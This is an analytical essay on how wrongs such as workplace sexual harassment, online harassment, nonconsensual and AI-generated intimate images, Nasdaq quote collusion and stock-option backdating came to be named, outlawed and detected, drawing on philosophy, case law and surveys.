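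The phrase was older than the Ithaca meeting. In *Yet Further Antedating of "Sexual Harassment"*, Fred Shapiro (2014) found a *Yale Daily News* report from April 1971 in which a woman told a visiting federal team that "sex harassment is an integral component of sex discrimination". The newspaper reported that this was apparently a "new idea" to the team. In *Another Antedating of "Sexual Harassment"* (Shapiro, 2022), he calls Farley's claim to have coined the term "quite erroneous". He is right that the phrase was already in use, although Farley's group may have arrived at it independently. Their use of it came with an organization, a newsletter and, by August, a story in the *New York Times*.

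### From a word to a legal claim

Women were already suing before the speak-out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination in employment, and between 1974 and 1976 six federal trial courts published opinions on whether it covered sexual harassment. Five ruled that it did not, mostly because they considered the harassment a personal matter. The sixth ruled that it did, in *Williams v. Saxbe* in April 1976. In July 1977 a federal appeals court reversed one of the five rulings in *Barnes v. Costle*, and other courts followed.

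Catharine MacKinnon was one of the few people who answered when Sauvigné wrote to women lawyers asking about such cases. Her 1979 book, *Sexual Harassment of Working Women*, gave the fullest analysis of the legal claim. In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, proposed guidelines that covered both forms of harassment. The Nation's *Sexual Harassment Law Was Shaped by the Battles of Black Women* credits the guidelines to Eleanor Holmes Norton, who had worked with Wood's supporters as New York City's human rights commissioner. The Supreme Court accepted both forms in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* in 1986.

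### Fricker's argument

Fricker (2006) introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice", and her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* made it widely known. "Hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation. A person suffers this injustice when a conceptual gap unfairly prevents her from making an important experience intelligible. The argument, as applied to Wood, has four premises.

1. Wood was harmed. She lost her job and then her claim for benefits.
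2. She could not make what had happened intelligible to the investigator, or fully to herself.
3. The obstacle was a gap in the concepts people shared, where "sexual harassment" should have been.
4. The gap existed because women had little part in the work that creates and spreads concepts, especially in journalism, politics, law and universities.

The fourth premise makes this an injustice. A patient whose illness doctors do not yet understand may be just as unable to explain herself, but Fricker calls that bad luck. She argues that people try hardest to understand things when it benefits them. Men dominated the relevant professions, and they did not benefit from a concept that condemned their own behavior.

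Fricker says less about how a missing concept stops someone from being understood. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy 2023) explains this using the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account, in which a description works only if the listener will draw the right conclusion from it. An official in 1974 who heard "the professor made me uncomfortable" was unlikely to conclude that Wood had good cause to quit, while one who hears "the professor sexually harassed me" could well conclude that. On this account, a new word doesn't help the speaker until her listeners have learned what follows from it.

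### Did Wood understand what had happened?

Nobody seriously disputes that Wood was harmed, but Clanchy points out that the second harm depended on the benefit rules. If everyone had received a basic income regardless of why they left work, Wood would not have needed an official to understand her.

The second premise is more doubtful. *White Feminist Gaslighting* cites transcripts of Wood's hearing, where she called the professor a "dirty old man" who made "palpably sexual gestures" and treated women as "second-class citizens". Before resigning, she had complained to his superior, who dismissed the complaint. Berenstain concludes that Wood understood perfectly well what was happening to her and that people in power ignored her. She criticizes Fricker for relying on Brownmiller's guesses about Wood's state of mind instead of Wood's own testimony.

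The complaint to the superior is the best evidence of what she understood in 1974, because she made it before she met Farley's group. Her statement in the press release that such treatment is "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation" is just as clear, but it is weaker evidence because she had been talking to activists for weeks by then.

Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, offers a way to keep much of Fricker's theory. Some victims suffer a cognitive harm because they cannot understand their own experience, while others understand it but suffer a communicative harm because they cannot communicate it to others. A group may have concepts that its members use easily but outsiders do not share. Fricker has replied to critics that her theory always allowed for such concepts, since by shared concepts she meant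 only those that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. Goetze treats both harms as the same injustice because in each the experience is unintelligible at the moment when it matters.

This repair seems sensible, but Goetze still puts Wood among the victims who could not understand their own experience, which is hard to accept given the hearing record. If we move her to the other group, her case is no longer evidence that victims lacked the concept, only that the people she told did.

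Fricker's stronger claim may still be true of other people and other conduct. Rowe (1973), in a report to MIT's Academic Council, described the "minutiae of sexism", incidents so petty that women might not even identify them, "much less" protest. Farley's students could each describe how a man had mistreated them, but they learned how common such treatment was only by comparing stories, which is naming in the broader sense.

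### A missing concept or a wrong one?

Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that a distorting concept can do the same damage as a missing one. Her example is Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everyone involved already had the concept of rape, so a new word would not have helped. Some were reluctant to apply the concept to Turner because people tend to picture rapists as strangers or monsters, and he fit the image of a "golden boy".

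The history of harassment supports Falbo fairly well. American officials had been examining sexual conduct in workplaces since the nineteenth century, and they understood it through the concept of vice. In *The Women's Movement against Sexual Harassment*, Baker quotes a warning from a 1911 federal study of women's occupations and criminality that "great laxity obtains" where the sexes worked together. Even reformers who blamed men treated the problem as a moral one. They wanted to limit women's hours, ban night work and keep women out of some occupations, so the burden of the remedy would have fallen on the women whom employers had abused.

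By the 1970s, people usually thought of sexual harassment as "personal". The judges in the early Title VII cases knew what the plaintiffs said had happened, but dismissed it as a private dispute. Three of the five losses came in 1976, after the term "sexual harassment" had appeared in the national press. Some of those judges may not have come across the term, but the plaintiffs' lawyers had explained the conduct and why they thought it was discrimination. The lawyers' difficulty was that the judges already considered such conduct personal, and so reached the wrong conclusion.

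### Who was left out?

Berenstain objects mainly to the account of the concept's origins, because Black women in the United States had been describing and resisting sexual coercion by employers long before 1975. Harriet Jacobs wrote in 1861 about the master who began whispering "foul words" to her when she was fifteen. Nancy White, whom the anthropologist John Gwaltney interviewed for an oral history, summed up the reasoning of white men who preyed on Black women as "If I want to do it and you can't stop me", then too bad for you. White was describing harassment as an exercise of power, an analysis that white feminists later presented as their own discovery.

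Black women were also prominent in the lawsuits. Three of the first six plaintiffs, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were Black. Barnes and Williams worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. As Baker explains, these women knew that courts had already applied Title VII to racial harassment, and they used those precedents. A judge had ruled on Barnes's case by August 1974, before Farley's students began comparing their experiences. (Wood's own race is uncertain. Clanchy and several others describe her as Black, but Berenstain found a 1940 census entry that lists her as white.)

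This evidence refutes the idea that nobody understood harassment until a group in Ithaca named it. It partly supports and partly undermines Fricker's fourth premise. Black women had even less influence over newspapers, courts and universities than white women did, so Fricker should expect their understanding to have spread slowly. Her premise holds up better as a claim about which concepts spread than about who first has them, provided that she does not treat women as a single group. The people who eventually spread the term also fit this account, since they included a former reporter teaching at a university, a law graduate and a city commissioner. But Title VII was also only a decade old and more women needed to keep their jobs, and one case cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

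Laura Beeby suggested in 2011 that the professor "might be both a perpetrator of sexual harassment and a victim of hermeneutical injustice", because if nobody had the concept, he lacked it too. Fricker's theory excludes him because it requires the victim to belong to the group that was shut out of making concepts. Clanchy would drop that requirement and accept Beeby's suggestion, on the ground that a person is worse off if he cannot see that he is acting wrongly.

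Beeby's point is reasonable in general but doubtful for this professor. Berenstain reports that he had tried to block Wood's hiring and then campaigned against her, which suggests he meant to humiliate her. The objection is still useful because it shows that a shared gap in understanding does not explain who suffers from it. The professor was better off if nobody understood what had happened, so the gap harmed only Wood, who needed an official to understand it.

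### Borrowed condemnation

In *New Words for Old Wrongs*, Maitra (2018) argues that a label that successfully fills such a gap presents the unfamiliar experience, at least at first, as a new instance of a wrong that people already condemn. She also argues that this comparison distorts the experience, as it did with both "statutory rape" and "sexual harassment".

Farley's group rejected the names "coercion," which likens the conduct to extortion, and "intimidation," which likens it to making threats. The name it chose, "harassment," suggests persistent pestering, so it fits a man who brushes against his assistant every week better than one who propositions her once and fires her the next day. Lawyers then also compared the conduct to discrimination, which gave victims a statute to sue under but required them to show that they were mistreated because of their sex. That is hard to show when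 a supervisor propositions both men and women, although his employees may suffer just as much.

The early picture of a boss demanding sex also left out hostility from coworkers, which involved no offer of a promotion. At the Peabody Coal Company, male coworkers stripped a miner named Frieda Myers and covered her in grease. Women in mining and construction had to campaign for a broader definition that covered such treatment.

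When people use an existing word for a newly recognized wrong, others may still apply the word's old tests. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, which Fricker also discusses, a man phones the police to report that a stalker is harassing him. The officer asks about injuries, threats and damage to property, and when the man reports none, says it is not a police matter. Campaigners against online abuse later borrowed similarly from sexual harassment. The distortion is probably worth accepting, because a wholly new word would have given Wood's investigator no reason to approve her claim. But it is a reason to expect that the first definition of a wrong will need revision.

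### What victims could have reported

The first premise holds. The second is true of Wood only in the sense that she could not get officials to accept her account. The third has to allow for the concepts officials already had, which misled them. The fourth plausibly explains why some people's understanding did not reach others. Together the premises give little support to the view that victims had nothing to report.

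In August 1976 the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centers and working women's organizations. Every one that replied had received calls about sexual assault or coercion connected with work. Few had any information on the subject, and none had a program for it. Three years earlier, an official at an equal opportunities agency said she did not know how many verbal complaints of sexual harassment it received, according to a newspaper item in *Antedating of "Sexual Harassment"* (Shapiro, 2005). Women were reporting the conduct, but the organizations they told were not set up to count or compare the reports.

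A form with a fixed list of problems, like the 1980 household survey, will miss a problem that isn't on the list, even when victims can describe it. Wood's case would be recorded under "personal reasons", along with those of people who quit to move closer to their parents. Asking workers in 1974 whether they had been "sexually harassed" would have been little better, since many would not have known what the question covered. They could have said whether a supervisor had touched them and whether they had left a job because of it, but someone would still have had to compare their answers. Farley's open discussion produced that kind of answer only because the women trusted one another, and the organizers of the speak-out kept reporters away to protect the same kind of trust.

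In the United States, the first known traces of sexual harassment date from the seventeenth century, when indentured servants fended off their masters' sexual demands. Women at Yale were treating harassment as a distinct kind of sex discrimination by April 1971, and the Ithaca group brought the lasting name into public use in 1975. The rule followed in April 1976, when the court in *Williams v. Saxbe* became the first to read Title VII as covering harassment. That ruling was also the first enforcement, if a private lawsuit counts. If enforcement requires a public agency, a better candidate is the $2,000 that Myers won from Peabody in 1977 before Kentucky's human rights commission. On these dates, about three centuries passed between the first known traces and the recognition of harassment as a distinct wrong in 1971, and the rule came five years later.

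## Online harassment

Online harassment often comes from strangers or former lovers rather than bosses and coworkers. *Addressing Cyber Harassment* (Citron, 2015) defines it as a "persistent and repeated course of conduct targeted at a specific person" that is meant to cause severe emotional distress and does so. Victims often fear physical harm as well.

The term covers several kinds of abuse, which are wrong for different reasons.

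- Threats: someone says that he will hurt or kill the target. One message can be enough.
- Cyberstalking: one person pursues another through repeated messages or posts. Each may be harmless alone, and the wrong lies in the repetition.
- Publishing private details, or doxing: someone posts a home address, telephone number or Social Security number so that others can use it.
- Group attacks: many people go after one target at the same time, sometimes at an organizer's request.
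- Sharing intimate images without consent: someone publishes nude or sexual pictures of another person. The pictures may be real or faked.

Attackers often combine several kinds of abuse. *The Continued (In)visibility of Cyber Gender Abuse* (Citron, 2023) describes the case of Nina Jankowicz, a researcher whom the Biden administration chose in April 2022 to lead a new board on disinformation. Strangers published her address, threatened to kill her and put her face into a pornographic video. She was nine months pregnant, and she resigned within about a month.

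### A thousand rude messages

Suppose a thousand people each send a woman one rude message. The messages hurt her about as much as if one person had sent them all. But by Citron's definition, none of the senders has harassed her, because none acted repeatedly. Small changes to the case would change that conclusion.

| Variation | Who has done wrong? |
| --- | --- |
| The senders know nothing of one another | Nobody, beyond being rude |
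| One person sends all thousand messages | That person, by repetition |
| An organizer tells the senders to write | The organizer, and any senders who knew the plan |
| One sender threatens to kill her | That sender, whatever the others did |
| One sender posts her home address | That sender, whatever the others did |

The target may be unable to tell an organized attack from a spontaneous one. In 2023 a *USA Today* reporter exposed a channel called "Project Mayhem" on the messaging service Telegram, whose 1,500 followers took part in what they called "online raids". Someone posted a target's social media accounts, and followers flooded the accounts with death threats and racist pictures. The evidence of coordination was in the channel, which the targets had never seen, and according to the newspaper's headline they did not know that a campaign was behind the abuse.

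It seems right to leave the uncoordinated crowd outside the law, because otherwise whether a rude message was an offense would depend on how many strangers happened to send one the same day. A platform can still help the woman by filtering messages from people she doesn't know, without finding anyone guilty.

### Stalking becomes a crime

On July 18, 1989, a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. In response, California passed the first American law against stalking, which took effect on January 1, 1991. The state also stopped its motor vehicle department from giving out people's addresses on request, which had been routine.

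An attack on a well-known victim evidently does not guarantee a law, or one that would have covered the attack. *Cyberstalking and the Internet Landscape We Have Constructed* (Baer, 2010) points out that the new law would not have covered Schaeffer's killer. Until 1994 it required a "credible threat" of death or serious injury that put the victim in reasonable fear. Schaeffer's stalker had sent threats, but her producers never told her about them, so they could not have put her in fear. In 1982 a stalker had already stabbed another actress, Theresa Saldana, ten times, and no stalking law followed.

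Stalking is an unusual crime because it consists largely of acts that are legal individually. Baer calls cyberstalking a "crime of accumulation", since it may involve nothing but words. By 2010 every state had a law against stalking or harassment, and 46 states explicitly included electronic messages. Federal law took longer to adapt. According to Citron's *Combating Online Harassment*, a 1996 statute applied only if the stalker crossed a state line, and Congress extended it to stalking by computer in 2006.

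### From LambdaMOO to Gamergate

In 1993, before most people had used the internet, the journalist Julian Dibbell described in the *Village Voice* an assault in LambdaMOO, a virtual world made entirely of text, where users typed what their characters said and did. A user who called his character Mr. Bungle ran a program that made other people's characters appear to perform violent sexual acts in a crowded virtual living room. The next day, one of the women he targeted demanded his removal. Users met to debate it but reached no agreement, so an administrator deleted the character on his own authority. LambdaMOO's founder then set up a system of petitions and votes.

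The LambdaMOO community punished the offender within days. It could act that quickly because its users had all seen the event or could read about it on the same message board, and because someone could delete an account. Outside that small community, the episode was mostly a curiosity.

Two attacks in 2007 drew wider attention. Kathy Sierra, a popular technology blogger, gave up blogging after a mob sent her obscene messages and death threats. On AutoAdmit, a discussion site for law students, anonymous users posted sexual descriptions of female students and included the students' real names. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in *Haterz Gonna Hate?*, her review of Citron's 2014 book for The Nation, that nearly forty people posted the abuse but only seven were ever identified. The lawsuit against those seven ended in a settlement, and years later a search for one student's name still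 brought up the posts.

Citron began writing about online abuse that year, and commentators told her it was "no big deal". In 2009 she published two articles comparing this reaction to earlier attitudes toward sexual harassment at work. One of them, *Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment* (Citron, 2009), argued that police and the public regarded rape threats and doctored photographs as harmless teasing that women should expect online.

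The 2014 campaign known as Gamergate made that view harder to hold. Two years earlier, Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of video games, had received rape and death threats when she tried to raise money for a series about sexism in games, and someone had made a game in which players beat up her picture. In Gamergate, a much larger mob attacked Sarkeesian, the game developers Zoe Quinn and Brianna Wu, and other women in the industry, accusing them of ruining games with political correctness. Sarkeesian cancelled a talk at Utah State University after someone threatened a mass shooting there. In 2015 Citron wrote that the harms of online harassment had become part of the national conversation.

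In 2014 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, ran the first of three surveys on online harassment. It asked Americans whether they had ever experienced any of six things online. Pew classed name-calling and deliberate embarrassment as less severe, and physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment as severe.

| Survey | People questioned | Experienced any of the six | Experienced a severe kind |
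| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 2,849 | 35% | 15% |
| 2017 | 4,248 | 41% | 18% |
| 2020 | 10,093 | 41% | 25% |

The 2014 survey questioned only internet users, but these percentages are for all adults.

### Many reports, no pattern

Victims complained to police and platforms throughout this period, and the word "cyberstalking" was in use by the late 1990s. The problem was therefore mostly how institutions handled the complaints, and had little to do with lacking a concept for the harassment.

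Police officers and moderators usually judged each message on its own. State laws typically require a threat to be "unequivocal, unconditional, and specific", in Nussbaum's summary, and few online threats are. A woman could therefore receive five hundred unpleasant messages without any one of them showing a crime. Stalking laws allow police to consider the messages together, but many officers did not know those laws or how to trace an anonymous sender.

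Police often told victims to ignore the abuse or go offline. This advice does not help a victim whose employer can find the posts. It also leaves less evidence on record, because a victim who closes her accounts stops collecting it, and an officer who sends her home may never open a file.

No single person or organization received all the complaints about online harassment. Holly Jacobs, a graduate student, found that nude photographs she had sent to a former boyfriend had been posted on more than 300 websites, some with her contact details. Someone emailed the pictures to her part-time employer, and her dean received anonymous calls accusing her of sleeping with students. Jacobs had taken many of the photographs herself, so she sent the sites copyright complaints, but the sites ignored most of them. Federal agents told her they could do nothing because the attacks were not a matter of national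 security. Her employer, her dean, the websites and the agents each knew about some part of the abuse, and only Jacobs was in a position to connect the parts.

Distance made this worse. Nussbaum had a stalker of her own, a former student who sent her abusive messages for almost three years. She did not go to the police because she thought officers in Chicago would not care about a man in another city, and officers in his city would not care about a woman in Chicago. She gave his emails to officials at her university, but none of them ever mentioned that he had probably broken two federal laws.

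The platforms had the most complete records, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from most liability for what users post, so they had little legal reason to search those records for patterns. Complaints were also easy to fake, so a platform that only counted them would have identified Sarkeesian, the victim, as the offender. Her attackers sent the fundraising site Kickstarter hundreds of false reports that she was a fraud, and reported her Twitter and Facebook accounts for hate speech, spam and terrorism.

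### What a label can do

In Pew's 2017 survey, little more than a third of the people who had experienced the conduct in its list thought that their most recent experience was harassment. Some of the others had presumably shrugged off an insult rather than misunderstood what had happened. Even so, a survey that asked only about "online harassment" would get a much lower figure.

In 2017, Lindsay Blackwell and three colleagues studied the effect of labeling abuse on HeartMob, a website where people describe online abuse, choose categories for it and ask volunteers for help. They interviewed 18 users, including targets and volunteers. Targets said that having their experience labeled as harassment made them feel believed, while a platform's ruling that a post broke no rules had the opposite effect. The labels also encouraged volunteers to help. The researchers argued that visible labels would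 show other users what a community does not accept.

This is useful evidence of what a name does for someone who already knows she has been hurt, and it resembles what happened in Farley's class at Cornell. But the study covered only 18 people who had sought out a support site, so it can't show how labels affect victims in general, and it did not measure whether labeling reduces abuse. Agreed terms may help officials more. In Stanford CIS's *Giving names to online harassment*, Citron welcomes an attempt to define the various kinds of abuse, mainly because it could educate the police. She says people's current idea of harassment is "too loose".

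### A civil-rights claim and its critics

Citron wants the law to treat much online harassment as discrimination. Attackers often choose targets because of their sex, race or sexual orientation, and the abuse drives victims out of work and public discussion. Employers search for applicants' names and pass over those whose results are full of lies and nude pictures. Victims close their blogs and accounts. Civil rights law already forbids people to interfere with someone's work because she belongs to a protected group, so Citron argues it should apply to this abuse. She also expects the law to change attitudes, as she thinks it did when courts recognized sexual harassment as discrimination.

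Sex discrimination describes some parts of online harassment much better than others. In 2020, 33 percent of women under 35 told Pew that they had been sexually harassed online, compared with 11 percent of men the same age. Women were also somewhat more likely than men to report stalking (13 percent compared with 9 percent). But slightly more men than women reported at least one of the six kinds of abuse the survey covered.

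Nussbaum finds the proposal compelling but doubts that workplace law transfers easily. A demand for sex in return for a promotion has no obvious online equivalent. A hostile environment is also hard to define when the environment is the whole internet and one abuser occupies a tiny part of it. Motives are unclear as well. Her own stalker's messages were full of hatred of women, but he also resented her as a member of a white academic elite that he blamed for his drug addiction. She asks how a court could establish what a mob intended.

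Another objection is that such laws would punish speech. One blogger dismissed the problem in 2009 as "people saying mean things". Citron replies that the First Amendment gives little or no protection to threats, extortion or lies about private people, and less protection to nude photographs than to political argument. She adds that harassment also silences its victims. These are good answers for the worst abuse, but weaker ones for the rude crowd, whose messages may contain nothing the law could punish.

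In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Over two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Colorado convicted him of stalking on the basis that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The justices feared that under that standard alone, people would avoid lawful speech in case someone misread it.

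Citron thinks the Court worried about the wrong person's speech. She complains that some justices laughed during the argument, and that police and prosecutors now have another reason to ignore stalking complaints. The decision makes some cases harder, especially those against deluded stalkers who believe their messages are friendly. But she goes too far in saying that victims must now tolerate "objectively terrifying abuse". The Court rejected a stricter test that would have required prosecutors to prove that a stalker meant to threaten or knew he was doing so. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also noted in a separate opinion that laws against repeated unwanted contact raise fewer free-speech problems than laws that punish a single statement.

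### Laws on intimate images

In 2005 New Jersey was the only state that banned sharing nude images without consent, but by 2015, 25 states did. Citron gives much of the credit to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which she founded with Jacobs and another law professor, Mary Anne Franks. Franks helped draft state laws and a federal bill. So legislators heard a clear story from a victim and received a text they could enact, as the claims-making account would predict. The spread of camera phones probably also helped, since it created more victims.

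Some officials used existing laws rather than waiting for new ones. California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, used laws against extortion and identity theft to charge website operators who solicited nude photographs and then demanded money to remove them. In January 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned one operator from the business.

These laws depend on a view of consent that took time to win acceptance. Citron argued that permission depends on context, so sending a lover a nude photograph is not permission to publish it. Many people had thought that a woman who gave a man such a photograph had let him do as he liked with it.

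### AI-made images

Faking images used to require skill. By 2023, American high school students were making fake nudes of their classmates with "nudify" tools, which alter an ordinary photograph of a clothed person to show them nude. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made by AI. It gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

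James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported his plea on April 7, 2026, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he sent real and AI-made nude images to at least six women. He also made a video depicting one victim having sex with her father and sent it to her coworkers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

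Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how the case developed. One woman went to her local police after nearly two weeks of anonymous messages. Meanwhile Strahler, posing as a sympathetic friend, offered to keep his phone on for her at all times. When police questioned him, he admitted sending the messages, but he started again within months. Investigators then searched his phone and found that he was also harassing two other women he had dated, a pattern that no single victim could have reported.

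*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced the man to 15 years in September. Most of that must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and obscene images of children, because the Act's maximum sentence is two years for an adult victim and three for a minor.

Federal prosecutors charged two more men in May 2026. One of them, a 20-year-old from Texas, had allegedly posted 113 albums showing at least 50 women. Beck observes that the early cases involve prolific or unusually persistent offenders, and doubts that the Act will do as much about someone who fakes a few pictures of one classmate. In June the Justice Department also announced the seizure of two websites that showed faked images of famous women, after a tip from Italian authorities. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the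 Manhattan district attorney seized a dozen more in September, with images of 1,200 people.

The rules for platforms are newer. The FTC (2026) began enforcing them on May 19, after reminding 15 large companies of their duties. It then warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to victims how to report platforms that ignored them. These reports give one agency a collection of complaints about many platforms, which nobody had when Jacobs was writing to 300 sites.

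Free-speech advocates worry that a 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking it. The false reports against Sarkeesian suggest that they are right to worry, since harassers could use the removal process against their targets. State laws face similar objections. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is unsympathetic to Musk but argues that the law is badly drafted.

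Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts more of the burden on platforms by requiring them to protect users from illegal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom opened an investigation into Musk's social network X on January 12, 2026, after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over one week (Computer Weekly, 2026). More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Not every such image was of a real person who had objected.

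Recognition took weeks in this case. The images were public, a research group could count them, and a regulator already had the power to act. The investigation has been slower, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. A month earlier, in *Ofcom to crack down on spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes*, Ofcom (2026) had told companies they had only weeks to put measures in place against such images.

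The British law also has gaps. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the law does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. The law is also hard to enforce against foreign sites. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, says in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, that fines are hard to collect from companies with no British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its income, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. A site can therefore shut out British visitors when Ofcom takes action against it and easily let them back in later.

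### Has harassment declined?

There is little sign that new laws and platform rules reduced online harassment. The share of Americans who had experienced severe harassment rose between the first and last of Pew's three surveys, while states were passing these laws and the large platforms were adopting their rules. But Pew asked whether people had ever been harassed. Someone threatened in 2013 would say yes in all three surveys, so the share could grow even if there were less abuse each year. People may also have become more willing to describe an incident as stalking or sexual harassment.

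The survey figures therefore can't show that the laws failed. To find out whether harassment fell, researchers would need to ask the same questions every year about the previous twelve months. Counts of prosecutions and deleted images would not be enough, because either better enforcement or more abuse can raise both.

### Rules that came before the names

| | Cyberstalking | Sharing intimate images |
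| --- | --- | --- |
| First known trace | 1994 or earlier | 1980 or earlier |
| Name | By 1999 | By 2013 |
| Rule | January 1993, Michigan | By 2005, New Jersey |
| First enforcement | By 1996, Michigan | By 2012, New Jersey |

Michigan's stalking law, which took effect in 1993, covered electronic messages. Legislators could act early because they only had to add a new medium to an offense they had just created. In 1994 the state charged a man who kept emailing a woman after she had told him to stop, and he pleaded no contest in 1996. The Attorney General's 1999 report to the federal government had "cyberstalking" in its title.

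Nude photographs were published without their subjects' consent before the practice was known as "revenge porn". In 1980 *Hustler* magazine printed a nude photograph of a Texas woman that a neighbor had stolen and submitted with a forged consent form. New Jersey banned the practice within the next 25 years. The best-known early conviction under its law was that of Dharun Ravi, a Rutgers student who in 2010 used a webcam to spy on his roommate with another man. The roommate killed himself soon afterward. The term "revenge porn" was in use by 2013, when Holly Jacobs was campaigning against it under that name. The legal scholar Danielle Citron prefers "nonconsensual pornography", since the people who post such pictures are not always seeking revenge.

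## Patterns in records kept for other purposes

Targets of online harassment complained, but nobody put their complaints together. Other wrongs produce no complaints, because the victims are infants or because each victim loses too little to notice. These wrongs can still come to light if they leave traces in records. An analyst works out what the records would look like if everyone behaved properly, then compares that with the actual records. Sutherland also worked from files, but he counted decisions in which a court or agency had already found a violation. A list of share prices or a box of X-ray films contains no such finding, so the analyst has to infer the wrong.

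Executive stock options are a simple example. An option usually lets an executive buy shares later at the market price on the day the company grants it, so an option is worth more if it is granted when the price is low. Suppose a month has 21 trading days and the company picks the grant day without regard to the price. The chance of picking the day with the month's lowest price is 1 in 21. The chance of doing so for two grants in different months is 1 in 441, and for six it is about 1 in 86 million.

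An executive with six such grants was almost certainly not just lucky, but weaker records need more careful interpretation. Among 10,000 executives with three grants each, about one would have a perfect record by chance. The calculation also assumes that the price does not affect the choice of day. A board that liked to grant options after a bad week, to keep up morale, would choose the day with the lowest price more often than 1 time in 21 without falsifying anything. Most of the work in such studies is ruling out explanations like this.

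### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, were planning to study how the gap between buying and selling prices changed during the day. Ritter describes in *Forensic Finance* (2008) how they noticed that prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths were almost absent from their data. They checked their downloads and programs, then got the same result from a second data source. Nearly 60 dealers had apparently avoided half of the available fractions for almost two months.

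Without odd eighths, the narrowest possible gap between a dealer's two prices is a quarter of a dollar instead of an eighth. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would lose $250 instead of $125. Any dealer could have won business by quoting an odd eighth, and with so many dealers competing, one would expect somebody to try. Christie and Schultz considered the pattern strong circumstantial evidence that the dealers were implicitly colluding.

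The SEC investigated, and the dealers settled investors' lawsuits for more than $1 billion. Dealers began using odd eighths almost as soon as the findings became public. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for avoiding odd eighths that so many dealers would share and then drop at once, though a dealer who had one might have changed his quotes to escape suspicion.

Publicity ended the practice on Nasdaq, but such patterns remained useful to researchers. In *What is Forensic Finance?*, a survey of research on financial misconduct, Griffin and Kruger (2024) report that one of them and his colleagues looked for rounded prices in the municipal bond market about thirty years later. They found that rounding was common and often went with higher dealer markups.

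### Options with convenient dates

Backdating a stock option means choosing its grant date afterward, when the low point in the share price is known. This is legal if the company discloses the discount and accounts for it correctly, but a company that hides the discount misstates its profits and may be committing fraud. In January 2000, for example, Apple announced that it had granted Steve Jobs options on 10 million shares a week earlier. The closing price on the stated date was $87.19, the lowest in two months, and by the day of the announcement it had reached $106.56. Seven years later, Apple admitted that it had chosen many grant dates retroactively.

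David Yermack of New York University had noticed part of the pattern by 1997. Share prices rose a little over 1 percent more than expected in the month after a grant. He inferred that companies were making grants just before they announced good news, a practice later called spring loading.

*Options Study Becomes Required Reading* (Stecklow, 2006) reports that Erik Lie, a finance professor, took up the question after he failed to show that options led executives to take more risks. Lie examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Share prices fell before the grants by nearly as much as they rose afterward. The whole stock market also tended to rise in the week after a grant. Spring loading could not explain this, because an executive may know that his own company has good news coming but not what the market will do next week. Someone who picked the date a month later would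 already know what the market had done. The pattern was also weaker at companies that made their grants on the same date every year and so had little choice of date.

A change in the law allowed a better test. Executives had been able to wait until the tenth of the following month, or sometimes longer, to report a grant. From August 29, 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Randall Heron and Lie found that 13.0 percent of grants before that date fell on the day with the month's lowest price, compared with 8.2 percent afterward and the 4.8 percent expected by chance. The suspicious price movements continued at companies that ignored the new deadline but nearly disappeared at those that reported on time, and there was no pattern when a company reported a grant the same day.

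Together, the two comparisons make a strong case that backdating was common, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Accounting scandals might have made every executive more cautious in 2002, but that would not explain why prompt and late reporters differed afterward. Late reporters might have been badly run in other ways, but that would not explain why the pattern weakened when the law changed.

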